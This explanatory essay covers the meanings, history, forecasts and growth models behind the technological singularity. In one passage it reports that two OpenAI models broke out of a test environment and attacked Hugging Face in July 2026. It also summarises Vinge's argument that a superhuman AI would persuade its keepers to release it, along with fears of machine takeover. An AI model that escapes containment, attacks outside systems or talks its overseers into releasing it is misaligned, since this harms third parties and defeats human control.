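# The technological singularity and its place among existential risks

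## What is meant by the singularity?

The technological singularity is the hypothesis that technical progress, above all in machine intelligence, will speed up so much that human affairs change beyond prediction or control. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as density does at the centre of a black hole. In discussions of technology, people use it in many senses, some of them incompatible. Two people may therefore agree about every fact but disagree about whether the singularity is impossible or has already begun, because they define it differently.

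### Superintelligence, feedback and growth

Most versions of the idea depend on superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses a three-step scale. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. So a machine that slightly outperforms the best mathematicians and engineers at their own work is AI+, but may still be far from superintelligence. The scale assumes that intelligence is a single thing that people can measure and compare across very different systems. Chalmers makes this assumption for simplicity and acknowledges that others might reject it.

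Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build their more capable successors. Using one AI model to debug the training code of the next is already a limited form of it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reserves the full term for the point where AI can do this repeatedly with minimal human guidance. No company had met that standard as of August 2026, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing. The loop can also involve hardware. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between AI that improves AI software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that improves chip production. The software loop is the fastest, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

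The consequences of such a loop depend on the kind of growth it produces. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. In symbols, a quantity x grows exponentially if dx/dt = kx, with k constant. Such growth can be slow. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. A quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to increase by the same factor.

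In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity itself, so dx/dt = kx², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next takes four, then two, then one, and infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), where t is time and T is the date at which x becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. On a graph, it appears as a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches ever more steeply but never crosses. Thorstad cites a 2014 model by Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

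A quantity whose percentage growth rate keeps rising does not necessarily become infinite in finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives the example dx/dt = (1 + log x)x, in which x grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, x becomes infinite in finite time. Both kinds of growth are super-exponential, and quite small changes in the assumptions are enough to turn one into the other.

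An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but an existential one only if civilisation never recovered. A singularity is not by definition either of these. Chalmers lists both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race among its possible results.

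### Four senses of the word

Chalmers treats the *intelligence explosion* as the core sense of "singularity". This is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving the design of machines. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. An intelligence explosion doesn't require faster computers, so Chalmers distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which fast machines design faster ones. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that runs twice as fast. The successor does the same amount of work in one calendar year, the next machine does it in six months, and the infinite series finishes within four years. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every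 finite level by then. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics rule this out. The argument requires only that the physical limits lie far above the human level, which Chalmers thinks likely.

Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who introduced the term, stressed a *prediction horizon*. His 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* describes a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Once minds greater than human ones drive events, people can no longer foresee what comes next, just as an outside observer can see nothing past the event horizon of a black hole. This claim is about human knowledge, and it could hold even if progress after that point were slow.

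The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil describes the singularity as a period of *accelerating change*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the definition from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005): a future period in which technological change is so fast and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil expects it around 2045. In his account, growth rates become enormous but stay finite, and the curve only appears to break.

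Finally, the word can mean a *vertical asymptote* in a model, the date T at which an equation gives infinity. Sandberg lists this as "infinite progress" and adds that few people, if any, find it plausible as a forecast. An equation that fits past growth well may still be a fair guide until shortly before T, when something it leaves out becomes dominant. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity are useful even though they also contain infinities, which mark the limits of where those theories apply.

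### Where the typologies disagree

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, uses three "schools" instead of these four categories: accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. He gives each school a core claim and a strong claim. The core claims, which support one another, are that technological change speeds up further change, that minds better than ours would make the future much stranger than new gadgets could, and that smarter minds can build still smarter ones. The strong claims contradict one another. In the strong form of accelerating change, technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely. The strong horizon claim is that the world after superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable. The strong explosion claim is that each improvement in intelligence sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar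 size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, so progress departs from the old curve. Somebody who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past superhuman AI to the year 2099 therefore contradicts both the horizon school and the explosion school.

Sandberg accepts those three as the main groupings but finds nine meanings in the literature. One of them is the inflexion point, at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Yudkowsky had already rejected that meaning because he saw it as a bare definition, with no argument for why the moment should matter. *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, instead divides the field by who becomes superintelligent, which is either software or people who enhance their own brains and bodies until they count as "posthuman". The editors hold that both scenarios involve acceleration and discontinuity,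 and they treat that combination as necessary and sufficient for a piece of writing to be about the singularity.

That test excludes a case that Sandberg counts as a singular event. In a "linear takeover", human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate and eventually overtakes it. People are taken by surprise because they notice differences in ability near the human level much better than differences far below it. Since nothing accelerates, the case lacks one of the two features that Eden and colleagues consider necessary.

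The typologies also classify the same writers differently. Yudkowsky places Kurzweil among those who expect change to follow smooth curves, while Eden and colleagues cite him for both a "rupture in the fabric of human history" and the event horizon. Kurzweil's book supports both readings. Sandberg likewise finds several meanings in Vinge's essay alone, so it is safer to classify claims than writers.

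### An exact formulation, and three futures

Thorstad, building on Eden and colleagues, gives the most exact recent statement. A singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. For Thorstad, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. The acceleration is sustained through many orders of magnitude. The discontinuity is a state in which human destiny lies with artificial agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

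"Accelerating" growth can be understood in absolute or relative terms. If a quantity rises from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4, its relative growth is constant because it doubles each time, but its absolute growth is accelerating because the second increase is twice the first. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in absolute terms, whereas hyperbolic growth accelerates in both. Thorstad allows the hypothesis to include either exponential or hyperbolic growth, but notes that most advocates have something faster than exponential in mind.

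Three imagined futures show how much the senses of "singularity" differ. In *steady overtaking*, AI passes the best humans at everything, but progress never speeds up. In the *tenfold burst*, AI makes research run ten times as fast for a few years, and then progress levels off. In *fifty exponential years*, technology (measured, say, by computing power per dollar) doubles every two years for half a century, which is 25 doublings, or a factor of about 33 million.

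| Sense | Steady overtaking | Tenfold burst | Fifty exponential years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | No, the rise is not rapid | Only if the burst ends in superintelligence | Only if machines drive the growth and it ends in superintelligence |
| Prediction horizon | Yes | Only if superhuman minds appear | Only if superhuman minds appear |
| Accelerating change | No | For a few years | Yes, if it transforms human life |
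| Vertical asymptote | No | No | No |
| Thorstad's hypothesis | No | No, the growth is not sustained | Only on the absolute reading, and only if what grows is the intelligence of self-improving machines |

Steady overtaking counts as a singularity only by Vinge's test, but it still ends with machines that outclass people at everything. Any danger from sharing the world with such machines would exist even without an intelligence explosion, though people would have more time to prepare.

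*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to sceptics by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, defines the hypothesis more weakly, as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. The tenfold burst would meet this definition but not Thorstad's. Evidence that growth will flatten long before machines are a thousand times as intelligent as people, if intelligence can be measured that way, would count heavily against Thorstad's version but hardly at all against Davidson's.

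### The case for dropping the concept

Sandberg records that by 2009 some critics had already argued for dropping the term because it had so many meanings. A more developed philosophical argument is a trilemma aimed at people who believe that a singularity is likely soon and that humanity should act now to make it go well. The argument is that their central concept is literal, metaphorical or meaningless, and that each option is a problem for their position.

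Literally, a singularity is an infinity, like the value of 1/x at zero. A simple formula for water circling a drain gives the water's speed as a constant divided by its distance from the centre, so the speed at the centre is infinite. This infinity is an artefact of the formula, since real water never moves infinitely fast. Metaphorically, the word means a radical change brought about by technology, which people usually predict by extrapolating a growth curve. But early data that fit an exponential curve also fit a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, which later flattens, as growth in nature generally does. If the word has neither sense, claims about the singularity are meaningless and no observation could disprove them. Researchers would do better to abandon the word.

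How serious this objection is depends on which narrower sense of "singularity" is meant. The literal horn is correct about the vertical asymptote, but almost nobody forecasts one. The objection is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's accelerating change. The logistic equation is dx/dt = r(K − x)x, where r is a constant and K is the ceiling. While x is far below K, K − x barely changes and growth is practically exponential, so early data reveal very little about where the ceiling is, and anyone who argues from the curve alone has no good answer to this.

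The prediction horizon is most open to the charge of meaninglessness, because an "absolutely unpredictable" future is compatible with anything that happens. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To predict its moves, a person would have to play at its level. Yet a weak player can predict with confidence that Deep Blue will win. The more modest claim that people can predict the result, but not the steps leading to it, is testable.

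The intelligence explosion is the most defensible of these senses. Chalmers's core sense specifies a mechanism, machines designing better machines, and an outcome, superintelligence. Neither is infinite or a figure of speech. Giving up the infinity does not seem to force a retreat to metaphor and extrapolated curves, contrary to the trilemma, because Good's reasoning extrapolates no curve. Even a logistic curve would meet Chalmers's definition, provided that it climbs quickly and its ceiling lies far above the human level. Good's reasoning may be mistaken, but a hypothesis that the data fail to settle deserves low confidence rather than dismissal as nonsense. The trilemma is a good argument against using the bare word as though it named one thing, but it does not refute the more specific claims.

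### "In the singularity"

Current usage is looser than any of these definitions. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opens his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The event horizon belongs to Vinge's sense and the takeoff to Good's, but the rest of the essay fits neither very well. It forecasts systems that find novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, although Vinge's horizon is supposed to limit such predictions. Altman also concedes that using AI tools to do AI research is not the same as an AI rewriting its own code autonomously, and calls the current feedback loop a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The essay otherwise describes a mild form of accelerating change, in which the singularity "happens bit by bit" along "one smooth curve", and people in the 2030s still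 love their families and swim in lakes.

In July 2026 Altman went further and told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The news reports defined the word in three ways. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described it as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, described it as the point where the technology can improve itself, and Axios as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, wanted to see an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, which none of those definitions requires. He found neither in the Hugging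 Face attack, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down.

Whether Altman was right depends on what the word means. If it means that AI contributes to building better AI, the statement was true by July 2026, and arguably well before. If it means an intelligence explosion, that contribution must also be causing a rapid rise to superintelligence, and neither Altman's remark nor the attack is evidence of that. Elon Musk agrees with Altman that "we are in the Singularity", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places the world in its "foothills". Axios reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". This is a weaker claim, since an exponential can continue for decades without an explosion and never reaches an asymptote.

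## Where did the idea come from?

### A sentence in an obituary

The earliest known use of "singularity" for the future of technology is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who helped found modern computing. Ulam briefly mentioned a conversation about the ever faster changes in technology and in how people live. He wrote that these changes seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

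This sentence contains too little to be the origin of the whole idea, though later writers have treated it that way. It doesn't mention intelligent machines, gives no date, and leaves open whether either man expected the event. Ulam was paraphrasing, so nobody knows which of them chose the word. He had also written the first draft "in haste" to meet a deadline, as he explained in writing to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer (Ulam, 1957).

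"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. Near such a point, a function comes arbitrarily close to every value instead of simply climbing to infinity. If Ulam meant the term technically, it fits unpredictability better than runaway growth, but he may have meant only that the break would be fundamental. Von Neumann certainly did expect a different disaster. Ulam records that after the Second World War, von Neumann considered another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, but turned out to be wrong.

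The fear that machines might overtake people is older than the word "singularity". In an 1863 newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines were evolving and would one day rule over people. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Unlike Good's work, neither the letter nor the lecture depends on machines that design better machines. In Butler's letter, people make the improvements.

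### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good worked with Turing on breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, where the two also talked about intelligent machines, according to Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report on early neural networks, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. This was three years before the talks to which Barrat traces the idea of the intelligence explosion. In the same report, Good warned that the result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

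Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might build a machine that could design a better one. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and one that matched the baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better one. Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. If an American and a Russian machine came first, he supposed the two machines would meet at a summit and decide to merge.

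*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the text people usually quote. Most of this long paper is about how a brain, or an artificial neural network, might store memories and meanings, and only a few sentences are about the intelligence explosion. The paper opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good never explains what threatens human survival, beyond a remark about problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat takes the threat to be the Cold War, which is plausible because Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and later described the opening line as his words "during the Cold War".

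Even in 1965, Good was unsure whether the new machine would help or harm the world. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth 100,000 million pounds to the world and valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but noted that "the sign is uncertain". By 1998 he had decided that the sign was negative. In a biographical note for an award, which Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he suspected "survival" in his opening line should now read "extinction". He believed that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

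### Solomonoff and Moravec

Good was writing when hopes for AI were at their highest. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 and finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after that.

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting at which the modern field began, was an exception. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) laid out a series of milestones: first a general theory of problem solving, then a machine that could usefully work on improving itself and another that could read almost any English text, then a machine near the human level in fields such as mathematics and science, then one that matched the whole computer science community, and finally one many times as capable. He also gave a small mathematical model in which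 progress reaches an "infinity point". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts this model among the little-known early attempts to put an intelligence explosion into equations.

Solomonoff worried less about hostile machines than about technology arriving faster than people could absorb it. He listed a century of inventions, from relativity and aeroplanes to fusion bombs and computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. In his view, people had used nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He proposed having the machines explain each new technology, and thought people would be foolish to use any that the machines could not help them understand.

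The roboticist Hans Moravec approached the question through hardware. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even basic vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were sufficient and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec disagreed and began to estimate how much computing power would match a brain. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) describes the method. Computer vision programs that do the same job as the human retina need about 1,000 million instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions per second. The forecaster then extends the trend in computer prices to estimate when a machine of that power will be cheap.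 This gives a date for the hardware, but software that thinks could arrive much later.

### What Vinge added

Vernor Vinge said he first used "technological singularity" in a panel discussion in 1982, according to an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He put it into print in January 1983, in a short piece for *Omni* magazine that he calls "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The piece already forecasts superhuman minds and makes the comparison with a black hole, but much of it is about a problem for writers. Vinge observed that anyone who sets a story more than a century ahead has to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

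In the same interview, Vinge said he had discussed Ulam's obituary of von Neumann when he looked for precursors for a NASA lecture ten years later. Vinge himself may therefore have made the connection to von Neumann afterwards. He also thought von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing", because it lacked what Vinge considered the cause of the singularity, the creation of something smarter than people.

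In his lecture *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. The link between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Good had mentioned breeding geniuses, but only as a fallback in case machines reached a limit. Vinge suspected that enhancing people would be easier than building pure AI, since it starts from a mind that already works.

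Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee the result rests on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, and Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce it, since a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight. People can imagine the weak kind by extrapolating from themselves, but they can't do this for the strong kind, for which Vinge offered only analogies, chiefly with the rise of humans among the animals.

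Vinge treated the singularity as a grave danger. Human extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening, since superhuman minds might keep human-level ones as components, much as people use animals. He did not believe that anyone could confine such a mind, because one that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually persuade them to release it. He also expected built-in rules to fail, since rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competition would favour the more dangerous models. Because that competition was both economic and military, a law against the technology would only ensure that somebody else built it first. Vinge thought people could still influence the starting conditions, but he admitted that he didn't know which conditions to aim for.

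He also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex chips. Clock speeds did stall around that time, but mainly because chips ran too hot. Total computing power kept rising as designers put more processors side by side.

### Kurzweil and the singularitarians

Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience in three books. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) bases its forecasts on a "law of accelerating returns", his version of accelerating change. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. The 2005 book calls the coming period neither utopian nor dystopian, but it is much more hopeful than Vinge's lecture.

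Meanwhile, a movement had formed around the idea, beginning among the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for life extension and human enhancement. One of them, Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept. The word soon came to mean an activist who tries to bring the singularity about. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the activists' beliefs in 2000 in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which describes the singularity as possible, beneficial, not mystical and worth working towards.

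In the same year Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to hasten the singularity. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned from how to build powerful AI to how to build "friendly" AI. In a later statement of its aims, the institute declined to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, and said it wanted to work out how to make the consequences good. It worried more about indifference than malice, because a machine that did not care about humans might take the scarce resources they need to live and use them for something else. It also disagreed with Moravec about what was holding AI back, suspecting that the field needed new insights in software more than faster chips. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

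Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded in 2009 with support from NASA, has little in common with Yudkowsky's institute except a similar name. The university is unaccredited and teaches executives and other leaders to apply fast-improving technologies to "humanity's grand challenges". Its founders saw these technologies as a way to solve global problems, whereas Yudkowsky's institute regarded one of them as a possible global problem. Others thought the whole subject was a distraction. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and contrasted it with serious problems such as nuclear proliferation and climate change.

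### What became of the forecasts

Quotation marks in the table show a forecaster's own words, and the remaining text is paraphrase.

| Forecast | What it said | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959, quoted by Muehlhauser | "a really useful artificial brain" in "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so between about 1972 and 1989, if it came within a century at all | Wrong, if it had to be able to design a better machine, as Good went on to suppose |
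| Good, 1962 | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | It did not happen, though Good gave only better than even odds |
| Good, 1970, quoted by Muehlhauser | An ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | Wrong |
| Moravec, in an early essay on robots in space | Truly smart machines by 2010, by analogy with evolution | Wrong |
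| Solomonoff, 1985 | A general theory of problem solving: "anything between 1 and 50 years is possible", with 2 to 25 "much more likely" | No accepted theory by 2010; the outer limit is 2035 |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | The "infinity point" about 11 years after hardware costs had fallen for forty years, so about 2036 | Open |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power to match the brain in supercomputers by 2010 | Right on his own estimate of the brain |
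| Vinge, 1993, abstract | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | Thirty years ended in 2023 without such an intelligence; whether the means existed is arguable |
| Vinge, 1993, main text | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Right about 2005; otherwise open |
| Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* | "the required hardware will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s" | Right on his own estimate of the brain |
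| Moravec, late 1990s | Human-level AI by 2040, and intelligence far beyond it by 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $1,000 computer matches the brain's computing power by 2019 | Wrong on his own estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI by 2029, the singularity by 2045 | Open |

Most forecasts of thinking machines whose dates have passed were wrong. The hardware forecasts did better, but their success depends on how much computing power each forecaster thought was equivalent to a brain. Moravec's estimate was 100 trillion operations a second, about what a high-end consumer graphics card can now do in simple arithmetic. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate was 200 times as high, so the same card would fall far short of it.

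Vinge's main forecast is hard to score, even with four years left. AI systems now outperform the best people at some intellectual work, but none does so at virtually all of it. But Vinge would also have counted a person working closely enough with a computer as superhuman, and in 1993 he thought that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, someone could declare the forecast fulfilled at almost any time.

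Many computer scientists of Good's time did not share the optimism behind his failed forecasts. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. Good's 1970 forecast was towards the early end of that range. Muehlhauser also found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups, one of them a close-knit circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. Agreement within such groups is weak evidence because their members had read and talked to one another.

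Good's expected date moved further away, from 16 years ahead in 1962 to about 24 years ahead in 1970. Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept his forecast of human-level AI at 2029 since at least 2005, and that date is now only three years away.

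## Does the historical record of growth point to a singularity?

One argument for a singularity extrapolates from past growth and does not depend on a theory of how machines might improve themselves. Growth has sped up over most of human history, and extending that acceleration forward gives a date when growth becomes infinite, or at least too fast for ordinary life to continue. The most famous of these dates, Friday, 13 November 2026, passed with more than 8 billion people alive.

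### The doomsday equation

The date comes from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They started from a hypothesis about cooperation. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills. People can communicate and form coalitions, and the three engineers suggested that humanity might therefore play its game against nature better as it grows. In that case a larger population would have a higher growth rate. They gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

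N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, the growth is very nearly hyperbolic, and N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87. The formula typically differed from the population estimates by about 7 per cent. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used the evidence of his day to predict doomsday to within 30 years.

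The choice of 13 November was a joke. The fitted date falls in mid-November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The population figures already rule out the formula, even though the date's margin of error, five and a half years either way, extends to 2032.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
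|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 |

The population was at first larger than the formula predicted, and it was still larger in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But by the 1980s it was growing more slowly than the formula required. The required rate rose from 1.6 per cent a year in the 1960s to 2.4 per cent in the 1980s, while the actual rate fell from 2 per cent to 1.8. By 2020 the formula required 14 per cent, and the population was growing by about 1 per cent.

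The fit failed because of the demographic transition, in which death rates fall as countries develop and birth rates follow some time later. The delay produced the very fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s. Then births fell too, from an average of 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. Cohen criticises von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by discussing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring the average family down to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected doomsday and thought some such mechanism would limit the population. Von Foerster's suggestions included legislation and heavy taxes on large families, but in most countries birth rates fell without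 either.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues offered an analogy with game theory but no economic mechanism. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a mechanism by combining Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits population with a later view that a larger population contains more inventors.

Suppose output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population and α is a number below 1. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and income per person falls as the population rises. In a Malthusian world the population grows whenever income is above a certain level, until crowding pushes income back down. Better technology therefore raises the population rather than income per person. The growth rates of population and technology, p′/p and A′/A, are related by p′/p = (A′/A)/(1 − α).

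Now suppose that each person has the same small chance of inventing something. An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it, so a population twice as large improves everyone's technology twice as fast. This gives A′/A = g·p, where g is inventiveness per person. Combining the two equations gives p′/p = g·p/(1 − α). The growth rate is again proportional to the population, as in the hyperbolic equation.

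Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. He also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that those with more land, and therefore larger initial populations, had faster technological change. This comparison is useful because it does not depend on a single curve of world population. But there are only a handful of such societies, and they differed in many ways besides size.

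A fuller version of the model also explains why hyperbolic growth ended. Population takes time to catch up with technology, so income per person gradually rises as technological progress speeds up. Past a certain level of income, people have fewer children as they get richer. Extra output then no longer leads to extra people, which breaks the feedback loop that drove hyperbolic growth.

The loop could in principle continue without population growth. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, notes that a larger world economy has more capacity to innovate even if families are small, and so might double faster still. So far, though, growth in world output has slowed, from roughly 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to roughly 3 per cent in the 2010s.

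### One curve or several?

All of this depends on very uncertain figures for the distant past. Kremer's population estimates for dates after 200 BC draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and those for earlier dates draw on archaeology and anthropology. His table lists 170 million people for the year 1, whereas the doomsday formula gives about 95 million.

Kremer replied that random errors should hide the pattern, not create it. If a historian underestimates the population in one century, growth up to the next century looks too fast. Small populations then seem to go with rapid growth, the opposite of what the model predicts. Three other data sets gave him broadly the same result. He conceded that a systematic bias would be more serious, but pointed out that the compilers of his main source saw history as bursts of growth followed by plateaus, which should have biased their estimates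 against his model.

Estimates of world output are weaker evidence than they look. DeLong (1998), in *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present*, built a widely used series by multiplying Kremer's population figures by income per person. For the years before 1820, he had to derive income from assumptions. In one version he held it constant in Asia and Africa from 1500 to 1820, and in another he inferred it from the rate of population growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses DeLong's data to show that economic growth rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, but part of that pattern comes from Kremer's population figures.

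Even perfect data would leave the shape of the curve open to dispute. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2000 that growth came in a few separate modes (hunting, farming and industry), each roughly exponential and much faster than the last. On this view, total growth can accelerate even though no single mode does. For example, an industrial sector that doubles every 15 years might emerge within a farming economy that doubles every 1,000. The sector is at first too small to affect total growth much, but as it becomes most of the economy, overall growth rises to the industrial rate and stays there.

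Kremer's own table gives Hanson some support. Population rose from 5 million in 5000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, doubling about every 980 years on average, and then to 610 million by 1700, doubling about every 920 years. On a hyperbola ending in 2026, the average doubling time would have dropped from about 2,800 years in the earlier period to about 650 in the later one. Other cut-off dates would give a less clear result, and the early figures are the least reliable.

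Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed this evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and rejected the claim that the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. He cited radiocarbon studies which suggest that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. He thought the most likely alternative to a hyperbola was that growth in each era followed no simple curve but had a rough upper limit on its speed.

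In the debate that followed, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested only a special case. If the growth rate is s·y^B, where y is output or population and s is a constant, B = 0 gives an exponential and B = 1 gives Kremer's hyperbola. But any B above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date, and Roodman's own estimate for world output since 10,000 BC was about 0.55. He also complained that few participants said what would count as a bad fit. Any curve fits any history if the forecaster can attribute the differences to unexplained error. A proper test checks whether the errors look random. An S-curve that went flat in 1950, for example, would fail this test because it would be too low in every later year.

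Roodman's model, which adds random shocks to accelerating growth, did not predict later output especially well. Fitted to the data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 per cent chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

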